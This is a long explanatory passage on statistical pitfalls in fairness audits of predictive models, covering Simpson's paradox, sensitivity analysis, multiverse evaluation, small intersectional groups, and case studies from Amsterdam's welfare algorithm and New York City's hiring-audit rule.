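Many audits of medical models check whether a model is equally accurate for each group. Even the best possible model can fail this check, as the court software example showed. Pfohl and colleagues examined six kinds of group difference and found that such a model was not certain to pass under any of them, so they consider equal performance an unreliable sign of fairness. Suppose a blood test puts half of group A at a 10% risk of a disease and half at 90%, while it puts half of group B at 40% and half at 60%. A doctor who always guesses the more likely outcome will be wrong for 10% of group A and 40% of group B. Without new information, the only way to equalise the error rates is to make worse guesses about group A, so a model that was wrong for 40% of each group would pass the audit while serving group A very badly.

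Hardt and colleagues would reply that equal error rates are still worth requiring, because the requirement gives the decision-maker an incentive to collect better information, such as a test that works well for group B. That is a reasonable argument for the requirement, but a gap in error rates doesn't always mean the model was badly built.

The reweighting that Pfohl and colleagues recommend can show where a gap comes from, but which variable to hold equal depends on how the groups differ. If the same symptoms imply the same risk in both groups but are more common in one, holding the symptoms equal removes the gap. If the disease is more common in one group but presents the same way in both, holding the disease equal removes it, provided the model does not use group membership. When the groups differ in more complicated ways, neither adjustment is enough, and holding the predicted risk equal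 works only if the predictions are already the best possible for each group.

In Californian census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the variation between racial groups in how well a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They explained less of the variation in how well a model predicted who had public health insurance. A gap that remains after adjusting for these characteristics suggests that people with the same characteristics have different probabilities of the outcome in different groups.

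All of this assumes that the data represent the people the model will be used on. If they don't, an audit can be wrong in ways that can't be detected from the data. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues keep 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of the people with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. A health survey could produce similar data if illness kept people from answering, and did so more often in one group.

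Consider 1,000 people in each group, all with a true illness risk of 50%. In the first group, the survey reaches 250 of the 500 sick people and 400 of the 500 healthy ones, so the risk appears to be 38%. In the second group, it reaches 125 sick people and 400 healthy ones, so the risk appears to be 24%. A model trained separately on each group's answers would look perfectly calibrated for both groups in the survey. In the whole population, it would underestimate the risk for both groups, and by much more for the second.

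The damage depends on what determines who is in the data. If inclusion depends only on characteristics that the model uses, the best model for the survey is also right for the population. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the best possible model for each group in the survey gives wrong risks, but two people with the same score still have the same true risk, whatever their group. If inclusion depends on both outcome and group, as in the example, people from different groups with the same score can have different true risks, and surveying more people in the same way would reproduce the error. To correct it, the auditor needs to know how likely sick and healthy people in each group are to answer.

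## Checking how easily the result would reverse

An auditor's result depends on the choice of groups and of what to hold equal, and another reasonable choice might have reversed it. To check for this, the auditor can work out how strong a factor would have to be to reverse the result, and see whether any other reasonable analysis reverses it. Searching for any division of the cases that reverses the result is a poor check, because one nearly always exists.

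### Sheep and goats

Suppose Zeus throws lightning bolts at a farmer's animals. In one year he hits 12 of the 25 sheep and 13 of the 25 goats, so he seems to slightly prefer goats. The farmer notices that some of the animals are dark and some have stripes.

| Animals | Sheep hit | Goats hit | Hit more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 of 25 (48.0%) | 13 of 25 (52.0%) | Goats |
| Dark | 7 of 11 (63.6%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | Sheep |
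| Light | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 3 of 9 (33.3%) | Sheep |
| Striped | 7 of 11 (63.6%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | Sheep |
| Plain | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 3 of 9 (33.3%) | Sheep |
| Dark and striped | 6 of 7 (85.7%) | 8 of 9 (88.9%) | Goats |
| Dark and plain | 1 of 4 (25.0%) | 2 of 7 (28.6%) | Goats |
| Light and striped | 1 of 4 (25.0%) | 2 of 7 (28.6%) | Goats |
| Light and plain | 4 of 10 (40.0%) | 1 of 2 (50.0%) | Goats |

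Dividing by colour reverses the order, and so does dividing by stripes. Dividing by both restores it.

The first reversal is the ordinary kind. Zeus hits dark animals more often, and 16 of the goats are dark, compared with 11 of the sheep. The second happens because stripes make a dark animal much more likely to be hit and a light one less likely. Among dark animals, sheep are more often striped (7 of 11 sheep, against 9 of 16 goats), and among light animals, sheep are more often plain (10 of 14 sheep, against 2 of 9 goats). Within each colour, a larger share of the sheep have the pattern that Zeus hits more often, which is enough for sheep to be hit more often than goats.

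If both species had the same mix of types as the whole herd, the goats' hit rate would be 5 points higher than the sheep's. If the farmer equalised only colour, or only stripes, the sheep's would be almost 2 points higher. With 50 animals, all of these gaps could easily be due to chance. If every count were a million times larger, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, but the order would still change twice. It could change again if the farmer also recorded horns. The answer depends on which traits ought to be held equal, which can't be determined from the table.

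### A reversing division almost always exists

If a firm promotes 98 of its 100 men and 2 of its 100 women, even this gap reverses when someone divides the staff into a certain two groups. In the first group, 98 of 99 men are promoted, along with the only woman. In the second, the only man is not promoted, and 1 of 99 women is. Women now have the higher promotion rate in both groups.

| | Women promoted | Men promoted |
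|---|---|---|
| First stratum | 1 of 1 (100%) | 98 of 99 (99%) |
| Second stratum | 1 of 99 (1%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The same recipe works for any two groups, provided the worse-off group has at least two successes and the better-off group has at least two failures. The first stratum contains one successful member of the worse-off group and everyone in the better-off group except one person who failed. The second contains everyone else. In the first stratum, the worse-off group has a success rate of 100%, and the better-off group has a lower rate because it still contains a failure. In the second, the better-off group has a success rate of zero, and the worse-off group has a higher rate because it still contains a success.

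A reversal is possible only if the worse-off group has at least two successes and the better-off group has at least two failures. This is because there are at least two strata, and the worse-off group can have the higher success rate in a stratum only if it has at least one success there and the better-off group has at least one failure.

One objection is that this division uses the outcomes, so it reveals nothing about why the firm promoted anyone. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar division to prove that a dataset with no disparity can be split into two parts with the largest possible disparities. The proof starts with two groups that each have as many successes as failures. One part combines the first group's successes with the second group's failures, which gives a gap of 100 percentage points in favour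 of the first group. The remaining part has an equal gap in favour of the second.

Their other example is more informative because it divides workers by employment sector. Overall, 20% of women and 20% of men have high incomes. In one sector the figures are 31% for women and 9% for men, and in the other they are 5% for women and 29% for men. Sectors are not defined by income, so dividing workers this way could help explain how the pay gaps arise.

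One restriction, then, is to allow only strata based on facts recorded before the decision, but this isn't enough if the records are detailed. If no two employees have the same combination of birthday, postcode and starting date, some rule based on those facts will reproduce any division of the employees, including the one in the table. That rule would be very long, so it helps to allow only simple rules, and it helps more to write them down before looking at the outcomes.

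Requiring a minimum number of people in each stratum prevents fewer reversals than one might expect. If each stratum must contain at least ten members of each group, the recipe still works with ten successful women and ten unsuccessful men instead of one of each. Some division therefore reverses the result whenever the firm has promoted at least 11 women and passed over at least 11 men.

A better restriction is on how strongly the strata are related to the groups and to the outcome, because a reversal requires both relations. For a reversal with two strata, the group that leads overall must also be over-represented in the stratum with the higher success rate, according to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Both relations are extreme in the promotion example, since the first stratum contains 99% of the men and 1% of the women, and nearly everyone in it gets promoted.

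### How often reversals occur

Once the strata are fixed, a reversal is possible only if the ranges of the two groups' rates overlap. If they do, some set of stratum sizes produces a reversal, as the Encyclopedia notes. When group B leads group A in every stratum, one such set has nearly all of B in its worst stratum and nearly all of A in its best.

According to the Encyclopedia, simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) suggest that a table filled with random proportions shows a reversal at most 3% of the time, both when every set of proportions is equally likely and under another standard assumption about how to draw them.

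The figure may not apply to audits. It describes a single division that nobody selected, while an analyst with a rich dataset can try dozens. If each division had an independent 2% chance of producing a reversal, trying 40 would give a 55% chance of finding at least one. Random tables also tend to have large gaps between the groups, while many audits concern gaps of a few points, which reverse more easily. However, reversals are rarer when the groups have a similar composition, as women and men do when divided by race.

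*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,880 instances of Simpson's paradox in census records with eight attributes and 1,464,250 in a health survey with 35. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons could have reversed. They include comparisons within small subpopulations and cases where the groups are tied overall or within the strata. The paper's definition also ignores any stratum that contains only one of the groups.

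Many of the reversals are also duplicates. If everyone in one office works the night shift and everyone in the other works days, dividing by office and dividing by shift give the same reversal. In the four datasets that Yang and colleagues examined, between 20% and 48% of the reversals were duplicates. To see which reversals were fragile, they changed 5% of the outcomes at random and repeated this 10,000 times. Reversals that involved more people were more likely to remain.

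If the answers to two survey questions are unrelated, the trend in a sample is as likely to go up as down, so a search through enough pairs of questions will find some reversals by chance. *In Search Of* (Downey, 2021) describes a reversal in an American survey about confidence in the press and attitudes to premarital sex. Among all respondents, those with less confidence in the press were slightly less likely to think premarital sex "not wrong at all", but within each political group, those with less confidence were slightly more likely to think so. Most of these trends were not statistically significant.

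Collecting more data does not always settle whether a reversal is there. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference*, prove that as records accumulate, a reversal can appear, vanish, appear in the opposite direction and vanish again, without end. This requires the new records to keep differing from the old ones. If all the records come from one stable population, the rates settle down and the switching eventually stops, unless the true rates are exactly tied. The theorem therefore matters mainly for institutions whose applicants or methods change.

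### How strong an unrecorded circumstance must be

Sensitivity analysis puts a number on the restriction about strength, and it works even for circumstances that nobody recorded. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 2. The lender says that some trait missing from the data, such as an unstable income, explains the gap. Let k be the factor by which the trait multiplies a person's chance of refusal, and let p(A) and p(B) be the shares of the two groups who have it. If the lender treats people with the same trait alike, the ratio of the refusal rates is

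RR = [1 + (k − 1) × p(A)] / [1 + (k − 1) × p(B)].

So k must be at least RR, because the top of the fraction can't exceed k and the bottom can't be less than 1. The ratio p(A)/p(B) must also be at least RR. Without the two 1s, the fraction would equal p(A)/p(B), and adding 1 to the top and bottom brings it closer to 1. These two requirements are known as Cornfield's condition, after the statistician Jerome Cornfield. For the lender, they rule out any trait that less than doubles the chance of refusal or is less than twice as common in group A as in group B.

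A trait that only just meets both requirements still isn't enough. Write m for p(A)/p(B). For given values of k and m, the fraction is largest when everyone in group A has the trait, so that p(A) is 1 and p(B) is 1/m. The trait can therefore explain the gap only if

k × m / (k + m − 1) ≥ RR.

Setting k equal to m and solving gives the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.41, so a trait cannot account for the whole gap if k and m are both below 3.41. One can be smaller if the other is larger: a trait that is 2.5 times as common in group A would have to multiply the chance of refusal by at least 6. For a ratio of 1.25, the E-value is only 1.81, so a trait that is twice as common in group A and doubles the chance of refusal could account for the whole gap. To reverse a gap within the strata, instead of just removing it, the trait must be stronger still.

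Whether a trait that strong is plausible depends on the setting, and the recorded factors give some idea. In Berkeley's six largest departments, men's admission rate was 1.47 times women's, giving an E-value of 2.30. The share of men's applications that went to departments A and B was about seven times the share of women's, and those two departments admitted applicants at about two and a half times the rate of the other four. Choice of department was easily strong enough to explain the gap. In the promotion example, the ratio is 49 and the E-value is over 97. Some way of dividing the staff would reverse that result too, but no ordinary fact about them would be nearly strong enough to do so.

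The E-value usually understates how strong a trait must be to explain the result, because it assumes the most favourable case, in which everyone in group A has the trait. A trait with k and m both equal to 3.41 would produce a ratio of only 1.72, below the lender's 2, if 60% of group A had it.

The E-value also depends on which outcome is counted. Suppose a bank approves 98% of one group and 96% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 1.02, which gives an E-value of 1.17, but the ratio of refusal rates is 2, which gives an E-value of 3.41. A bank that wanted the gap to look fragile would quote the first E-value, and a campaigner who wanted it to look robust would quote the second. Both are correct, but the first refers to a trait's effect on approvals and the second to its effect on refusals.

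An E-value for the estimate alone does not account for sampling error. If the data are compatible with any ratio from 1.1 to 3.6, it is prudent to compute the E-value for 1.1 as well, which is 1.43. The calculation deals only with missing traits, not with wrong records of the outcome or a dataset that leaves people out.

### Running every defensible analysis

Another way to check a result is to list the choices that went into it, run the analysis with every combination of reasonable alternatives, and look at the spread of answers. Psychologists introduced this method, called multiverse analysis, in response to findings that other researchers could not reproduce. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted it to fairness, using models that predict which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance.

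They first varied how the model was built. Nine decisions, such as whether to leave out race, how to group ages and which type of algorithm to train, gave 61,440 combinations. They then varied only how to evaluate a finished model. An evaluator could compare racial groups separately or compare the majority with all minorities combined. The evaluator could also keep or drop the smallest groups, and use everyone in the data or one of six subsets, such as only people in Los Angeles or everyone except non-citizens. That makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate the same model.

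Simson and colleagues measured bias throughout with the equalized odds difference, the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates between groups. It runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. They found that the same model could get very different scores when only the evaluation changed. They warn that a dishonest developer could exploit this to make a discriminating model look fair, which they call fairness hacking.

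For example, suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of the insured people in the white majority. In the minorities, it identifies 380 of 500 insured Black people (76%), 378 of 450 insured Asian people (84%) and 20 of 50 insured Native Americans (40%). If false positive rates are equal, the score depends on the gaps between these percentages. The same predictions give a largest gap of 44 points with the groups kept separate, 8 points without the smallest group, and about 2 points with all the minorities combined, since their combined rate is 77.8%.

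Publishing all the results makes this kind of selection much harder and shows which choices matter. But the number of analyses that support a conclusion is a poor measure of how well supported it is, because that number depends on how many versions of each choice someone happened to list. The farmer's four analyses are split evenly between sheep and goats. If he also recorded whether each animal's mother was dark, and mothers always matched their young, he could add another analysis in which the sheep do worse without having learned anything new.

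The alternatives must also be defensible. An evaluation restricted to Los Angeles is a reasonable test of a programme for Los Angeles but a strange way to judge a national one. To find reversals, one also has to record the direction of each gap. The equalized odds difference doesn't include direction, so a model could favour white people in one analysis and Black people in another and score 0.1 both times.

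### A reversal in a recommender system

Recommender systems decide which songs, posts or products people see first. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) studies two established ways to check whether such a system gives two groups of providers equal exposure. These checks can give opposite answers. One compares the groups' items within each user's list, counting only items relevant to that user. The other pools the relevant items over all users.

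In one illustration, "blue" items rank above "orange" ones for both a frequent user and a casual user, yet the average position is 4.7 for blue and 4.3 for orange, where a lower number is better. This happens, for example, if the frequent user's list has blue in position 1 and orange in 2 and 3, and the casual user's list has blue in 6 and 7 and orange in 8. The system has less information about the casual user, so it places all the relevant items further down that user's list, which contains most of the blue items.

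Prost and colleagues prove that the pooled gap depends on the gaps within users' lists, but also on how well the system ranks relevant items above irrelevant ones for each user, and on competition, meaning how many relevant items each user has. If twenty good songs suit one listener, they can't all be near the top, so musicians whose work appeals to such listeners get less exposure per song even if the system favours nobody.

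Prost and colleagues then found a reversal in a real recommender, which they don't name. In the pooled data, relevant items from one group had lower exposure than those from the other, but they had higher exposure after adjustment for users' past behaviour and the type of request. The adjusted figure is an estimate, because data from a real system rarely show whether more than one item would have satisfied a user for a given request. Prost and colleagues used experiments in which the system moved a randomly chosen item up the list, and they reweighted the results so that both groups had similar users.

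In 160 simulations where the true gap within lists was known, this method missed it by 0.9 percentage points on average, while the pooled figure was off by 4.0. That supports the method, but the simulations adjusted for every user characteristic that mattered. In the real system, the researchers had to choose which characteristics to include, and other choices might have given a different result. They withheld the size of the gaps, so readers cannot tell how strong an omitted characteristic would have to be to reverse the result again.

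### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a program for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, using data from 3,400 past investigations to train it. The program used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their sex, age or nationality. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted experts and tested the program for bias before using it on real cases, but the measured bias still changed direction.

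| Who decided | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The city measured the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

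The city corrected this by reweighting the training data. It gave past cases that deserved investigation less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for cases that didn't deserve investigation. In tests, the gap by nationality nearly disappeared. In the pilot that followed, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

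This isn't Simpson's paradox, because nobody divided one set of records in two ways. The widest contrast is between the first model in tests and the corrected model in the pilot, where both the model and the applicants were different. The reweighting was meant to change the result by nationality, and it probably explains much of that shift. It can't easily explain the shift by sex, because the corrected model still wrongly flagged men more often in tests, so that gap must have reversed between the tests and the pilot.

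Chance may have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 110 of the 800 women and 90 of the 800 men. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often than men. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise about one time in eight. The applicants or the investigators' standards may also have changed. The city acknowledged that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly subjective.

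The direction of the bias by nationality also depends on the measure. The first model wrongly flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, compared with 25.9% of Dutch ones. Combined with the city's figures, these rates imply that about 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applications were in order. If a model had wrongly flagged 30% of those applications in each group, the city's measure would have been 12% for non-Dutch applicants and 16% for Dutch ones, and the model would have looked biased against the Dutch.

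Reweighting can narrow the gap between two groups by increasing errors in one of them. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated medical data in which 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority had a condition. Reweighting counted each recorded case in the minority as about 0.8 of a case. The gap in missed diagnoses shrank, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, roughly 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy barely changed, so checking it would not have revealed the harm. In Amsterdam, a missed case would have spared someone an investigation, so the harm to applicants would have come from wrongly flagging more people with Western nationalities. Lighthouse Reports also found that the correction widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked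 for.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on the program in its public Algorithm Register, still states that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. That fairly describes the tests but not the pilot. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023 and went back to its caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

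## Measuring small groups and many groups at once

Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, but chance could still account for the gap between women and men. Groups defined by several attributes are usually much smaller, and an audit may have to compare thousands of them. Sampling error can make the rate an auditor measures in a small group far from the true rate. When there are many groups, some will look badly treated by chance alone. More data of the same kind would reduce both problems, but auditors often can't get enough, and the substitutes all have drawbacks.

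### How fast the data run out

Himmelreich and colleagues estimate how many groups a European audit might have to compare. Three yes-or-no attributes, a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 intersectional groups, without counting age. An audit of 10,000 people would average about four people per group, and many groups would be empty.

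The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error. For a rate p in a group of n people, it is

√[p × (1 − p) / n].

For an error rate of 10% in a group of 50, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about 4 percentage points. Measured rates fall within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. So if a program makes five errors in a group of 50, its true error rate for such people could be from about 2% to 18%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

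Comparing two groups takes more data, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose a program errs on 10% of one group and 15% of another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (called 80% power), with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. Each group then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680 people.

With 50 people in each group, the chance of detecting the difference is about 12%. An audit would need about 1.8 million people to have 680 in each of 2,592 groups, assuming the groups are of equal size. A random sample would need 680,000 people to include 680 from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

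### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose a program errs on exactly 10% of people in each of two groups. If an auditor tests 50 people from each, the measured rates will differ by about 5 points on average. Either group may look worse, but the size of a gap can't be negative, so these chance gaps don't average out to zero. With more groups, the gap between the best and worst results grows, because the auditor is comparing the luckiest group with the unluckiest.

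Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common ways of summarising how much a model's performance varies between groups all overstate the variation. For the variance, they derive the size of the excess:

expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error.

In one of their simulations, a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but the average squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 5.7 points. In data like these, the lowest measured accuracy for a group would be about 65% and the highest about 93%.

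The excess can also make one attribute look more important than another. Suppose a spam filter is 90% accurate for everyone, and an auditor divides 5,000 messages equally, first among 15 age bands and then among 40 languages. The gap between the best and worst groups would be about 6 points by age and 12 by language. The auditor might then try to fix a language problem that doesn't exist.

Lum and colleagues correct the excess in the variance by subtracting an estimate of the average squared standard error. Analysts often compute a margin of uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the original data and recomputing the result for each. Every new sample has the noise of the original data plus some of its own, so the analyst must subtract about twice as much. In the simulations with equal groups, the 95% intervals never included the true variance of zero when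 the researchers subtracted the noise once, but included it more than 99% of the time when they subtracted it twice.

Lum and colleagues then tested a model that predicts high incomes from 1994 US census records. Without the correction, the share of high earners the model correctly identified seemed to vary significantly by race and by age. With it, the data were compatible with no variation. This doesn't show that the model served everyone equally well, because the test could easily have missed a large disparity for the smallest racial group. That group made up 0.9% of about 14,650 test records, or roughly 130 people, and only the high earners among them count towards the share correctly identified.

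Testing each group separately creates the problem of multiple comparisons. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm, on average, for one in 20 of the groups that have no disparity. Suppose a program treats 20 of 1,000 groups badly, and an audit using this test has an 80% chance of detecting each of them. It will flag about 16 of the 20, along with about 49 of the other 980, so about three-quarters of its flags will be false alarms.

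The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 1,000 groups, each group is tested at the 0.005% level, and the chance of any false alarm in the audit is at most 5%. But with the same data, the audit would find only about two of the 20 badly treated groups. Restoring the 80% chance of finding each one would take about 2,100 people per group instead of 680. Himmelreich and colleagues recommend the correction only for independent groups, and say that overlapping ones, such as Black women and Latina women, need more care. The 5% guarantee does hold for overlapping groups, but the correction is then stricter than necessary.

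### Weighting groups by size

When Kearns and colleagues search for badly treated groups, they multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, partly to limit sampling error. For a group of 50 people out of 10,000, this reduces a standard error of 4.2 points to 0.02 points.

It reduces the gap by the same factor. A program passes the audit if, for every group,

(share of the population) × (gap from the overall rate) < ε,

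where ε is a limit that someone has chosen. If the limit is 0.01, a group with 20% of the population is protected against gaps of 5 points or more, and a group with 2% only against gaps of 50 points or more. A group with less than 1% has no protection at all, since even a gap of 100 points multiplied by its share is below the limit. A face-recognition program could fail on every member of the group and still pass. In a country of 50 million people, such a group could have nearly half a million members.

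Himmelreich and colleagues add that this weighting can discourage firms from collecting data. A gap of 70 points for a group that makes up 1% of a firm's data scores 0.007 and passes, but if the firm collects enough records to raise the group's share to 2%, the same gap scores 0.014 and fails. When the researchers added records from one small group at a time to real datasets, the unfairness score rose for every such group in two of the four datasets they highlight, and for most in the other two. An auditor could remove this incentive by using each group's share of the population instead of its share of the data, but small groups would still have less protection.

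Weighting each group's gap by the group's size is useful because a 10-point gap harms more people in a large group than in a small one. It suits an auditor who wants to reduce the total number of people harmed, but not one who has to check that no group is treated very badly.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

A multilevel model uses data on all the groups to improve the estimate for each. It assumes that the groups' true rates are scattered around a common average, and it moves each measured rate towards that average. Small groups move the most because their own data are the least reliable. In a simple version, the estimate for a group of n people is

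w × (group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate), where w = n / (n + λ).

λ controls how far the groups move. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses this formula to compare how stable a model's explanations of its decisions are across intersectional groups. The formula can also be applied to error rates.

Suppose the average error rate is 10% and λ is 80. If a program makes six errors in a group of 20, the group's observed rate is 30%, but w is only 0.2 and the estimate is 14%. For a group of 720 with the same observed rate, w is 0.9 and the estimate is 28%. A λ of 80 is suitable if true rates typically differ from the average by about 3 points. If they typically differ by 10 points, λ should be about 9, and the estimate for the group of 20 would be 24%. A full multilevel model estimates the spread of true rates from the data.

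These estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they can hide an exceptional group. If the program errs on 30% of people like those in the group of 20, the estimate of 14% is less than half the true rate. A Bayesian version of the model also gives a range, here about 8% to 21%, compared with about 10% to 50% from the group's own data. The narrower range is reliable only if the group resembles the others.

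The auditor must also decide what to move the rates towards. The rate for Black women could be moved towards the average for everyone or towards the rate predicted by adding the separate effects of race and sex. In the earlier example, the program erred on 30% of darker-skinned women, but adding the effects of sex and skin colour predicted only 14%. Moving the rate for a small sample of these women towards 14% would hide much of the harm that an intersectional audit is meant to find.

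### Allowing for chance in every group at once

An auditor can also keep each group's own rate but widen its margin of error. Ordinary 95% intervals for 1,000 groups will miss the true rate about 50 times. Simultaneous confidence bounds are wide enough to have a 95% chance of being right for all 1,000 groups, so they remain valid when an auditor searches for the worst group. Himmelreich and colleagues report that Cherian and Candès (2023) use bootstrapping to calculate bounds on performance for many groups at once.

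Correcting for many comparisons makes each group's estimate less precise. If an auditor uses the Bonferroni correction for 1,000 groups, the margin of error around a 10% error rate in a group of 50 grows from about 8 percentage points to 17. Methods that account for the overlap between groups can give narrower margins, because chance errors in the rate for women also affect the rate for Black women.

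In their 2025 paper, Němeček and colleagues prove a bound that covers every combination of d yes-or-no attributes. It applies to their discrepancy measure, the difference between a group's share of the winners and its share of the losers. If the data include at least N winners and N losers, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the largest true discrepancy exceeds the largest measured one by no more than

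4 × √[(2d + ln(2/δ)) / (2N)].

With 10,000 winners and 10,000 losers, the 95% margin is 14 points for ten attributes and 19 points for 20, although 20 attributes produce about 59,000 times as many groups. Adding attributes therefore widens the margin surprisingly little. But small groups have little effect on this measure. In the earlier example of 20 applicants with no chance, the discrepancy was only 4 points, so the bound can't rule out such treatment.

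*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) proposes counting only the part of each gap that chance can't explain. This "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. Suppose a program errs on 20% of a group and 10% of everyone else. If the group has 500 members, the interval runs from about 6.5 to 13.5 percentage points, so the excess is 6.5. If it has 50 members, the interval runs from about −1 to 21, so the excess is zero.

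The paper also uses this idea in training. Penalising every observed gap can reduce a model's accuracy to fix gaps that are only noise, so the paper's method mostly ignores gaps that chance could explain. This is sensible for training, but the excess is easy to misread in an audit, because a zero can mean either that a group has no disparity or that it has too few members to tell. A firm could also lower its score by collecting less data. The overall score is the average excess over all groups, so one badly treated group among a thousand would barely change it.

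### Who has to prove what

Himmelreich and colleagues set three requirements for measuring fairness to small groups. Minimal justice means that the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others, especially those with a history of discrimination. Weighting groups by size fails this requirement. Consistent conceptualization means that a measure must apply the same idea of fairness throughout. They say that a measure by Molina and Loiseau fails this because it requires equality but allows severe discrimination against a few people. Incentive compatibility means that nobody should be able to improve their score by collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong.

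Their own proposal asks whether a model is good enough for every group, instead of equally good. It has two versions. The optimist's test presumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist's test presumes that it is not. Let m be the measured accuracy in a group of n people and c the accuracy required. The group fails the optimist's test if

m + 1.64 × √[m × (1 − m) / n] < c,

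and passes the pessimist's test only if

m − 1.64 × √[m × (1 − m) / n] > c.

The table applies both tests with a required accuracy of 80%.

| Correct predictions | Measured accuracy | Plausible range | Optimist's test | Pessimist's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 50 | 84% | 75% to 93% | Pass | Fail |
| 36 of 50 | 72% | 62% to 82% | Pass | Fail |
| 420 of 500 | 84% | 81% to 87% | Pass | Pass |
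| 360 of 500 | 72% | 69% to 75% | Fail | Fail |

The data are enough to settle the verdict for the groups of 500, wherever the burden of proof lies. The verdict for the groups of 50 depends on the burden of proof, as it would for any result from 35 to 43 correct predictions out of 50. Himmelreich and colleagues think the choice between the tests should depend on the risks of using the model. A regulator licensing a program that diagnoses cancer has good reason to be a pessimist, while a court deciding whether to punish a firm may prefer to be an optimist.

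Some groups are too small to pass an exact version of the pessimist's test, even with a perfect record. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would get 13 out of 13 predictions right about 5.5% of the time, so a perfect record in a group of 13 doesn't establish 80% accuracy at the 5% level. The formula above gives a standard error of zero whenever every prediction is right, so a group of one correctly classified person would pass. Auditors therefore need an exact calculation for very small groups.

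The optimist's test has the opposite weakness. A group of 50 passes with a measured accuracy of 70%, while a group of 1,000 needs about 78%. Himmelreich and colleagues concede that this could reward a firm for not collecting data. When they trained models on growing amounts of data from 18 datasets, the optimist's score tended to rise because the models became more accurate. However, they tested the models partly on people they had trained them on, which may exaggerate the improvement.

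Both tests also become harder to pass as the number of groups grows. A model with a 95% chance of passing for each of 100 independent groups has less than a 1% chance of passing for all of them. The optimist can solve this with a Bonferroni correction, which makes it even easier for small groups to pass, but the pessimist needs more data. Both tests require only a minimum accuracy, so a model that is 82% accurate for one large group and 99% accurate for another would pass, though many people would call it biased.

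### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate the share of applicants a tool selects by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together, which gives 14 combined categories. If the tool gives scores instead, auditors use the share of each category that scores above the median. They then divide each category's rate by the highest rate to get an "impact ratio", the ratio that the 80% test uses. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, such as 0.8.

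The rule doesn't require a margin of error either. Comparing every category with the highest of 14 rates also tends to exaggerate disparities. If a tool had a 50% chance of selecting any applicant, and each category had 50 applicants, the lowest impact ratio would typically be about 0.6. With 200 applicants per category, it would still be just under 0.8.

The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish the category's size and selection rate and justify the exclusion. In DCWP's sample table, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of 17, compared with 215 of 412 white men. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so the ratio is weak evidence of how the tool would treat other Native American women. But these women are 0.7% of the applicants, so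 an auditor could leave their ratio out, and the table would then contain no ratio below 0.8.

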